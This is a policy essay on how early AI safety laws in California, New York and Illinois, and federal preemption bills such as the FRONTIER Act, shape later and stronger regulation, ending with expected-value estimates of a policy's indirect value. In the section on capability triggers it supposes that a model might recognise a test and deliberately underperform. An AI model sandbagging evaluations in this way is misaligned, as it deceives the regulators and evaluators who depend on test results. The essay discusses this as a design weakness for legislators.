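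In California, the same kind of constituency helped defend a climate law. In 2010, oil companies backed a ballot measure that would have suspended the state's limits on greenhouse gases until unemployment fell. Clean technology investors helped pay for the campaign against it, and about 62 percent of voters rejected it. California's emissions trading system, which puts a price on carbon, started in 2013. The limits might have survived without the investors, but people who benefited from one climate policy spent money to protect the next.

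The case studies focus on places that led on climate policy, so they can't show how often subsidies fail to bring about stricter policy. Montfort and colleagues describe the US Inflation Reduction Act, which gave large subsidies to clean energy in 2022, as a possible first step towards stricter climate policy. But in July 2025 Congress cut many of those subsidies short in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the same law from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. The companies that had invested because of the subsidies could not prevent the cuts. Three years may have been too little time for the new industry to become powerful, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to repeat the strategy with AI on a short deadline.

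Subsidies can also lose support as they grow. They become expensive, and Biber notes that early buyers of electric cars tend to be rich, while taxpayers in general pay for the discount. At some point a government has to change its approach, and the beneficiaries may resist the change.

### Who would gain from AI safety rules?

Mandatory audits create work for auditors, whereas a law that makes companies publish safety frameworks creates little work except for lawyers. In September 2026 California passed two laws that prepare for an AI auditing profession. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

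The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar frameworks. Another new California law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. An auditing company could therefore build up staff and income by checking chatbots before any state has many frontier developers to audit. Child safety rules would then have helped create a profession that could also check for catastrophic risks, though the two jobs need different skills.

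Auditors would have good reason to lobby for audits of more models, more often. They might also support a law that made passing an audit a condition of release. But they would probably not support a halt to frontier training, because an auditor would lose income if its largest client stopped training models. A solar company, by contrast, gains from the policy that sequencing is meant to reach, since a carbon tax raises its competitors' costs. Because clients usually pay their auditors, auditors may also prefer a standard that companies can pass.

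Security firms have similar interests. A rule protecting model weights from theft would bring them work, and stronger rules would bring more, but only while companies kept building models worth stealing. The closest match to the solar industry might be companies that sell equipment for monitoring AI chips. They would gain directly from an agreement to limit training, because governments would need to check compliance for as long as the limit lasted. This industry barely exists yet, so a government that wanted one would have to buy equipment or fund its development well before any treaty.

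The largest AI developers may also gain from existing rules. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, argues that a common template in the leading states may suit the biggest companies while also affecting start-ups that build on their models. If so, large developers have a reason to defend the template against repeal and perhaps also against further demands. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it supported both California auditing laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A national requirement could spare OpenAI from dealing with many state laws, so we can't infer from its support how strict a rule it would accept.

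### What the states did after SB 53

California passed the first frontier AI law in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, signed that December, and Illinois with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws and several other proposals up to June 2026. New York's law ended up close to California's, while Illinois's went further on audits.

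| | New York, first version | California SB 53 | New York, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control covered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths needed for a catastrophe | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

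New York is the best candidate for a case in which a weak rule took the place of a stronger one. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Hochul approved it only on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed that ban. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the change as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states, so California's weaker law gave her a respectable justification for dropping the ban.

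But California's example also made parts of New York's law stronger. The amendment added loss of control to the risks that developers must consider and halved the number of deaths needed for an event to count as a catastrophe. New York also kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. For someone mainly worried about AI escaping human control, the final version is better than the first in one important respect, though it no longer includes the power to stop a release.

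It is also hard to know what Hochul would have done without SB 53. She might have signed a stronger bill, or vetoed it as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Industry had fought hard against audits in both states, and CSIS links their removal from the New York bill to that opposition. The companies would have opposed audits even if California had passed nothing.

Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It went further than either by adding yearly independent audits, which no other American jurisdiction requires of AI labs, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). This is what we would expect from sequencing, at least across states. Legislators could concentrate on the extra requirement because other states had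 already settled much of the text. Massachusetts and Michigan were also considering frontier bills. Michigan's included audits too, but by June it was far from passing.

As compliance deadlines approached in 2026, states changed or delayed many AI laws passed only a few years earlier, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Colorado, for example, postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems from February to June 2026. Most of these laws deal with matters such as discrimination rather than catastrophe, but they show that a first law may not survive, let alone lead to a stronger one.

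### Do opponents use the first law as an excuse?

If weak rules commonly took the place of stronger ones, opponents of new AI laws would often say that existing laws are enough. The clearest example is the statement by Virkkunen, of the European Commission, that existing legislation can deal with rogue systems. She may be sincerely judging a fairly strong law, but her statement still gives governments a reason not to pass another.

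American opponents have relied more on the danger of a patchwork of state laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California's auditing laws, arguing that national and international standards were still developing and that the state would add to the fragmentation. This argument applies to any state law that differs from its neighbours', so each state that copies the California template makes the argument a little more effective against the next state that wants to go further, though it did not stop Illinois.

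Some people who favour disclosure are less clear about whether it should lead to anything else. AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. "Starting point" suggests that something should follow, but the same reason would apply just as well to prescriptive rules in three years' time.

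Many opponents of weak AI rules act as if they expect those rules to lead to stronger ones. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that misguided state mandates are spreading across the country. It cites a California requirement for online platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the requirement before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia. People who expected weak laws to satisfy the public would have less reason to fight them. But a company may also oppose a weak law because complying costs money, so opposition is only slight evidence that the next law would be stronger.

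### Copying, or responding to the same events?

States that pass similar laws one after another may be influencing each other or reacting to the same things. CSIS favours a version of the second explanation, that the rules evolved together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both that code and the report that shaped SB 53. The same few AI companies lobbied everywhere, and many of the same civil society groups took part. State legislators coordinated with each other, and the George Washington University centre thinks the three state laws look like an intentionally coordinated set.

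If one network of advocates was pursuing the same law in several states, the other states might have passed it even without California's success. Illinois legislators had proposed a frontier bill in early 2025, months before SB 53 passed. Events were also making legislators in every state more worried. Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, a month after Mythos had alarmed officials. A legislature with no California law to copy might also have acted that spring, although it would have needed longer to write the bill.

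CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while the moderate ones, which largely matched what companies already did, became law. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, when no American state had a frontier AI law that could have satisfied the demand for regulation. Strong bills were already failing for other reasons, including industry opposition and doubts about the evidence, so their later failures don't show that weak laws took their place.

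The order of events also fits poorly with sequencing. Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers, though it had no earlier frontier law. If living under a disclosure law made a state readier for audits, California should have been first. Its legislators had removed audits from SB 53 only the year before, and in 2026 they regulated the auditors instead. Newsom began asking for stricter rules only after the summer's hacks. So far, a first law seems to have made a stronger one easier to write in other states, but there is little sign that it made the state that passed it more willing to adopt one.

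Three states in less than a year are far too few to settle the question. 2027 should provide a better test, because California's next legislature can take up the November recommendations. It would be evidence for sequencing if auditors lobbied for the independent testing the recommendations call for, or if legislators cited reports filed under SB 53 to explain why they need more. If companies instead persuade legislators to wait because SB 53 is still new, that would be the first clear case of crowding out in American frontier AI law.

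## How can a first law be written so that it does not block a stronger one?

Legislators can refuse when companies ask them to wait before passing a stronger law, unless a higher level of government has forbidden them to legislate on the subject.

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling also overrides stronger ones. Federal medical privacy rules are a floor, so a hospital in a state with a stricter law has to follow the stricter one.

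The Clean Air Act sets a floor for factories, where states may impose tighter limits than the federal ones, and a ceiling for new cars. Only California may write its own car standards, and it needs federal permission. Other states can only copy them. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel the permission for California's plan to phase out petrol cars, so even an explicit exception to a ceiling may not last. SB 53 is also a ceiling for California's cities and counties, which may not add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

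Illinois could add yearly audits because nothing stopped it from going further than California. If a federal law barred states from setting stricter rules than its own, the next improvement would have to come from Congress, but states have passed all the American frontier AI laws so far.

How much a ceiling covers can depend on a few words.

| Wording | Where it appears | State laws it overrides |
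|---|---|---|
| "expressly regulates" | The 2003 federal law on junk email | Laws whose own text regulates the subject |
| "specifically regulating" | The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 | Probably any law that works mainly as a rule on AI development |
| "relate to" | The federal law on employee benefit plans | Laws that refer to the subject or have a connection with it |
| "new substantive obligations" on three listed subjects | The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 | Rules for AI developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |

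No earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock had to predict how courts would read it. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law shielded from such state rules. A court could treat some chatbot safety laws the same way. Idaho's, for example, applies to companies that operate chatbots, but they may have to change how they train the model to comply.

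### Federal proposals from December 2025 to November 2026

In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, tied some federal broadband money to states' AI rules, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt them. The order could not preempt state laws itself, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can do that.

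In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its ideas for AI legislation. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard and no state regulation of AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This would have stopped states from setting stronger rules for AI development while adding very few federal ones. States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and control over their own use of AI.

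The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, offered much more in return for preemption. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire independent auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. It would also have established CAISI, the federal testing center, in statute and given it the power to write binding rules and $100 million a year, ten times its budget. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors called Trump's new voluntary testing scheme an important step but noted that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

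In exchange, the draft would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. A document from Trahan's office listed laws the draft would preempt, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Bullock thought the draft would also override Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law.

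On 23 July the sponsors returned with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which left state laws on children, privacy and consumer protection alone and added a federal power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. But it dropped the three-year limit, replacing a broad, temporary ceiling with a narrow, permanent one. The bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protections, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the new text.

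Even a narrow ceiling would block much of what California is now considering. The state could not require the independent testing that Newsom's officials recommended in November, nor reports on more kinds of incident. A state might still be able to pass an emergency shutdown power or a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, because the three listed subjects do not clearly include either. The word "new" also makes it possible to argue that existing laws survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause is aimed at.

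In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

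By November the main House proposals had moved towards a federal floor. Trahan's revisions would let states keep stronger rules, as would the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Was a ceiling worth accepting?

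In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before any of these bills existed, Leicht argued that safety groups should accept preemption early in exchange for federal safety rules. Leicht expected that as voters paid more attention to AI, they would care about jobs and children, and Congress would write laws about those issues. Safety groups could try to add a clause on frontier models to such a law, but its sponsors would cut the clause as soon as they needed another vote. A new $100 million industry campaign fund could also scare politicians away from safety groups.

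Leicht concluded that safety groups and their opponents in industry would both lose influence, and that they should make a deal while they still could. Under that deal, Congress would override a fairly broad set of state laws and adopt strong but narrow rules for frontier developers. Leicht thought copying SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, and wanted at least something like light testing before release, or rules that apply to a company rather than to each model. Leicht advised against waiting for the midterm elections, because the new Congress would not sit until January 2027 and a partisan bill would probably fail in the Senate.

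Another reason to make a deal, according to Bullock, is that federal rules could do things that state laws cannot. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for both frameworks and audits. Bullock still thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block stronger state laws that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

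Opponents of the deal expected a weak ceiling to last much longer than its supporters intended. Carson, the head of ARI, called the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. ARI notes that California passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, so it can probably update SB 53 when necessary. Changing a federal law can take years, even when people generally agree on the change.

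Opponents were also right that their bargaining position was improving. The sponsors narrowed the preemption only seven weeks after releasing the draft. The summer's hacks probably do not explain the change, because the summary of the new bill is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The advocacy group Public Knowledge then backed the bill because the narrower preemption had addressed its main concern, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Its endorsement supports Bullock's prediction that some opponents would accept a narrow deal.

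In a September letter (ARI, 2026), Public Knowledge, ARI and other groups asked Senate leaders for more: government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a floor that states could exceed. At least one signatory had already supported a bill without such a floor. ARI's federal framework accepts narrow preemption under certain conditions, so the letter may describe what the groups want rather than the least they would accept.

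Leicht had also doubted that warning incidents would do much for frontier safety laws. But *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, after the hacks, senators from both parties were close to introducing an AI safety bill. Still, a year of better offers has not produced a federal law. If a catastrophe came in 2027, the people who turned down the June draft would have to show that it could have passed and still would not have helped.

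The change of control in Congress in January 2027 should strengthen supporters of a floor. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the year and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Some companies may therefore come to prefer a clear federal law. But one of their main reasons for supporting such a law is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which a floor would leave in place. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid such a patchwork.

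The ceiling had not won over the whole industry, since some industry groups also opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and a new House majority cannot override a veto on its own. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies when the June draft came out, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported.

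The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have published only an outline, and they must still write the exact wording of its floor, including how a court should decide which of two rules is stronger. New York's deadline for incident reports is plainly stricter than California's. But suppose a state required reports of near misses within 30 days, while federal law required reports of actual harm within three days. Each rule would be stronger in one respect, and a company could ask a court to strike down the state's rule.

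### Thresholds and review dates

An agency can revise a threshold faster than legislators can, so section 3 of the FRONTIER Act gives that job to an agency. The agency could change how much computing power a model must use to count as a frontier model, and how much revenue and spending its developer must have to count as large.

But the agency could only increase these thresholds. Under the same section, it was to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the thresholds because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If a model trained with half the threshold amount turned out to be dangerous, the agency could not bring it under the law. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by letting the Commission raise or lower the threshold and designate powerful models below it for the stricter duties.

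A flexible threshold can still fail if the person in charge of it does not want to regulate. Under the FRONTIER Act, that person would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. An official who could move the threshold in either direction could raise it until the law covered hardly any companies. Congress could guard against this by letting the agency lower thresholds on its own but requiring a congressional vote to raise them.

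Review dates force somebody to look at a rule again even if nobody has complained about it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years, and to publish the reasons for each decision on the thresholds. But the Under Secretary would only have to consider whether to raise the thresholds.

Reviews can also leave rules mostly unchanged. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. By contrast, a 2014 study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. Reviewing a rule therefore seems to matter less than who reviews it and whether they want to change anything. Legislators can depend less on the agency's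 willingness to act by deciding in advance what happens if it does nothing. For example, the compute threshold could fall by a set amount every year unless the agency published a reason to keep it.

### Clauses that expire, and clauses that start late

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Whether it helps a stronger law depends on which part expires. In the June draft, the sunset applied to the preemption of state laws but not to the duties of frontier developers. If Congress had done nothing for three years, the states would have regained the power to pass the preempted laws while the federal rules continued.

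Congress has made temporary limits on state laws permanent before. In 1998 it passed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, which it extended several times and made permanent in 2016. A ban on certain state rules about credit reports was due to end in 2004, but Congress removed the end date in 2003. By the time such a ban is about to expire, companies have built their business around it and will lobby to keep it. State legislators may also have stopped working on the subject.

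If the duties expire instead, opponents only have to block renewal. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks in 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal was still stuck in June 2026, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Frazier favours sunset clauses to keep bad regulation from becoming permanent, but warns that a vague clause also leaves companies unsure how far to adapt to a law that might soon expire.

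Frazier also recommends sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules under a state privacy law, and a court delayed enforcement of those rules. Frazier would have delayed companies' duties until the agency had hired enough staff. A sunrise clause protects companies from arbitrary enforcement, but a government that disliked a law could keep it from ever taking effect by not hiring anyone.

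A sunrise clause would be more useful on preemption. The FRONTIER Act sets no starting date for its ban on state rules, so the ban would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits, and in the meantime states could be unable to enforce their own versions of these duties. Congress could close the gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal rules had taken effect and the agency had licensed enough auditors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that the July text would keep state laws displaced even if a court struck down the federal rules, so Congress could also provide for state laws to return in that case.

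### Rules that start with a dangerous finding

Legislators can include a trigger in a first law, so that a duty starts only when a model shows a stated capability or an evaluator reaches a stated conclusion. The FRONTIER Act has a trigger for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, each of which would have to hire a licensed evaluator. If the evaluator found that a model's safeguards were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. An evaluator that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems even though the developer pays them.

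The bill's weakness is that it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" without naming a test result that would count as one. Two careful evaluators could disagree about the same model, and the one with more to lose from annoying its client might wait to call the risk imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for companies' risk managers, makes a similar criticism of California's recommendations and the federal proposals of November.

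A more exact trigger might require a report whenever a model breaks into a specified simulated company network without human help. This would be easier to enforce, but a developer could train the model to fail the test, or the model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. The test could also become irrelevant as other dangers appeared. An agency could update the list of tests, but the law would then need the same protections against a reluctant official as a law with a flexible threshold. A smaller developer would have no evaluator to make the report, even if its model were just as dangerous.

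### Emergency powers in reserve

A reserve power lets the government do in an emergency what it normally may not. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

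The government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen without such a law. The Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use the model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials used a law written for other purposes, and Anthropic had no set procedure for contesting the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could have asked for a hearing within ten days and received a decision within 30 days of asking.

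To protect companies from improvised orders, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act made section 8 the "exclusive means" by which federal officials, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This could block a better law. On the day the sponsors introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were promoting a separate one that would let Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If both bills became law, a court might decide that Homeland Security could not use its power when a catastrophe was imminent, because the FRONTIER Act would allow other powers only if they expressly referred to section 8.

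A later Congress could fix this by adding the reference, but it would have to notice the problem, and a president could not wait for an amendment during an emergency. The sponsors could have protected companies by requiring any agency that restricts a model to give its reasons and offer a prompt hearing, without saying which agency may act.

A reserve power also depends on who holds it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary consult the Under Secretary before finding an imminent danger but would not require them to agree. If an evaluator reported such a danger and the Secretary disagreed, section 8 would not require an order. Congress could require the Secretary to publish an explanation whenever they declined to act on an evaluator's report, which would at least make inaction harder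 to hide.

### What SB 53 would need

ARI's critique of SB 53 as a model for federal law lists several gaps, including a lack of verification, standards and emergency powers. California could fill these gaps without replacing the law.

California is closest to filling the gap in verification. Since the critique by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the state has created a framework for certifying independent organisations that review AI systems, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one. The legislature could add that duty and have it take effect once the state had certified enough organisations. It would also need to set a fallback date in case too few were ever certified. ARI wants the federal government to do the checking itself until private evaluators are ready. California could try the same, although Bullock doubts that any state agency can match the federal government's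 experience with complicated technical rules.

Legislators could supply the missing standards by letting a state agency set a minimum for safety frameworks and review it every year. Too vague a standard would produce more frameworks like xAI's, while too detailed a standard might require precautions that no longer worked. Legislators could also put the agency in charge of the law's compute threshold, with the power to lower it.

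The gap in emergency powers is the most serious, because a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. California's November recommendations include a power to order shutdowns. Legislators would need to decide which official could use it, what finding would trigger it and when an order would expire. They could start with the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident, which includes loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody is hurt. An official could then investigate a case like the Hugging Face hack immediately, and order a shutdown if the danger continued.

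If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act first, California could probably still adopt the shutdown power. But it could not require outside verification or make companies report more kinds of incidents to the state, so its officials would have less information for deciding when to use that power.

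## How can indirect value be estimated?

Whether California should give up a stronger law for a federal one depends on how likely the stronger law is to pass and how much risk it would remove. Nobody has measured either for an AI policy. People still act on guesses about both, and writing those guesses down at least shows which ones a disagreement depends on.

The value of an enabling measure is its direct effect, plus its indirect value, minus its costs. The indirect value is the change in the probability that governments adopt the target policy in time, multiplied by the risk that policy would remove. In symbols:

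*V* = *D* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *R* − *C*

*D* is the direct effect. *p*₁ is the probability that the target policy takes effect in time if the measure exists, and *p*₀ is the same probability if it doesn't. *R* is the risk the target policy would remove, and *C* is the cost, including what the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere. We express *D*, *R* and *C* in percentage points of catastrophic risk so that they can be combined. For example, if a year spent campaigning for a testing institute could instead have won a security rule that cut the risk by 0.05 points, *C* is at least 0.05 points.

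*R* can be very large. Greenblatt's original estimates of takeover risk would put it at 38 percentage points for a strong international agreement. A measure that raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point would be worth 0.38 points, probably more than the direct effect of most light rules. When *R* is this large, the formula is as easy to abuse as Winter and Bullock's argument from expected value, because nobody can check a small change in probability.

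*R* should also describe the cases in which the later policy is adopted only because of the measure. A government that adopts a strict law only because of an earlier reporting rule is probably reluctant, and may enforce the law weakly. The law could then remove much less risk than it would in a country that was always going to adopt one.

Some measures improve the target policy without making it more likely. The middle term then becomes *p*₁*R*₁ − *p*₀*R*₀. As an invented example, suppose a law has a 10 percent chance of passing whether or not inspectors are trained, but training them would raise the risk it removes from 10 to 15 points. The training is then worth half a point of expected risk reduction.

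### A rule that helps only if a window opens

All the figures in this example and the next two are invented. Suppose a reporting rule adds five points to the chance of a licensing law if a policy window opens, because legislators already have evidence to cite. If no window opens, the rule makes legislators complacent and takes three points off that chance. The probability of a window is 0.4. The net change is

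0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 points

If the licensing law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the rule's indirect value is 0.04 points, or a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If complacency lowers the law's chance of passing by four points instead of three, the net change in that chance is 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 points, so the rule makes the law less likely.

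With the original figures, the rule breaks even when the probability of a window is 37.5 percent. No one can forecast windows that precisely, so sensible people could agree about nearly everything and still disagree about whether the rule helps. Experiments on crowding out can't settle that disagreement, because none of them involved a legislature.

The example is more useful for deciding how to improve the rule. Halving the loss from complacency would raise the net gain from 0.2 to 1.1 points, while increasing the gain in a window from five points to six would raise it only to 0.6. An advocate with these beliefs should therefore spend the next month trying to keep people from mistaking the rule for a solution.

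### An agreement that needs two things at once

An agreement to limit frontier training needs political will from governments and tools to verify compliance. Suppose the chance of enough political will is 20 percent, and a research programme raises the chance of working verification tools from 30 to 50 percent. If the two are independent, the programme raises the chance of an agreement from 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3) to 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), a gain of 4 percentage points. If the chance of enough political will is only 2 percent, the gain is 0.4 percentage points, from 0.6 to 1 percent.

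When political will is that scarce, creating more of it does more good than improving the tools. Raising it from 2 to 12 percent, with verification still at 30 percent, would add three percentage points to the chance of having both. But raising political will by ten points may cost far more than raising verification by twenty, so the comparison also has to include costs.

Political will and the readiness of verification tools are probably not independent. Governments that badly wanted an agreement would pay for the tools themselves. If, for such governments, the tools would be ready 45 percent of the time without the programme and 55 percent with it, the programme adds only two points to the chance of an agreement. Assuming independence could also make the estimate too low, since some governments may refuse to discuss limits because they can't check their rivals. If the chance of political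 will were 30 percent once the tools worked, the programme would raise the chance of an agreement by six points, from 9 to 15 percent.

### Several campaigns and one law

Suppose a licensing law can pass only with a disclosure rule to supply evidence, a testing institute to examine the models, and a coalition to win the vote, and a separate campaign works on each. With all three in place, the law has a 12 percent chance of passing. The head of each campaign can truthfully tell a donor that without their work the chance would fall by 12 points. The three claims add up to 36 points, three times what the campaigns achieve together.

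Each claim is correct only if the other two campaigns succeed, and a donor deciding today can't assume they will. If the other two each have an independent 50% chance of success, a campaign that is sure to succeed adds an expected 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3 points. A donor who pays for all three should compare the full 12 points with the combined cost. To divide the credit afterwards, economists often use the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here only the last campaign to join adds anything, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets four points.

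Campaigns can also get too little credit. If the governors, Bannon and the safety groups could each have defeated the 2025 moratorium alone, the result would have been the same had any one of them stayed out. Asking what would have happened without each one therefore gives each zero credit, though together they clearly mattered.

### Opinions about goals, or reasoning back from the end

Funders have relied more on expert opinion than on this kind of arithmetic. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned the survey of intermediate goals that Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. Earlier, a funder who had discussed the subject for hundreds of hours with other experienced people reported very little agreement even about which goals would do more good than harm.

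The survey also asked which goals were missing from its list, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when AI would transform the world. Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder, with a policy on how readers may pass them on. At first it approved readers individually, but it later opened the folder to anyone with the link. The sharing policy has made it harder for outsiders to debate the rankings in public.

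One critic argued that researchers cannot find out which intermediate goals are valuable by running a survey. The critic thought they should instead start from the end goal, such as avoiding human extinction, work out what stands in the way, gather information on the available options, and invite criticism of the result. The critic did see some use in surveys because they let people in a field know what their colleagues think.

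A respondent's enthusiasm for funding a goal combines guesses about *p*, *R* and *C*, and doesn't show which of those guesses another respondent would dispute. Respondents who have read the same few essays also don't give fully independent opinions. The answers are old, too, since Rethink Priorities collected them around the time ChatGPT was released.

But reasoning backwards requires an end point, and people disagree about that too. Barnett and Scher would start from a global halt, Winter and Bullock from governments that can decide later. The survey's question about theories of victory could help, because it links each respondent's preferred goals to an overall plan. A testing institute that appears in several plans is a safer choice than an emergency power that appears in one.

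### A law that comes too late

A target policy that takes effect after the catastrophe removes no risk, so *p* should count only the cases in which the policy takes effect first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disclosure rule adds ten percentage points to the chance that Congress will adopt licensing in 2029. The rule adds five points to *p* if there is a 50 percent chance that the catastrophe happens before then, and one point if there is a 90 percent chance.

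For the same reason, bringing a law forward can be valuable even if it was bound to pass. If an enabling measure leads Congress to adopt licensing in January 2029 instead of January 2030, the value of the earlier start depends on the chance that the danger arrives during 2029.

AI is improving quickly compared with the speed of legislation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for the evaluator METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during some familiar delays if that pace continued.

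| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 15 | 4 | 18-fold |
| New York legislature's vote on the RAISE Act to its start | 18 | 5 | 32-fold |
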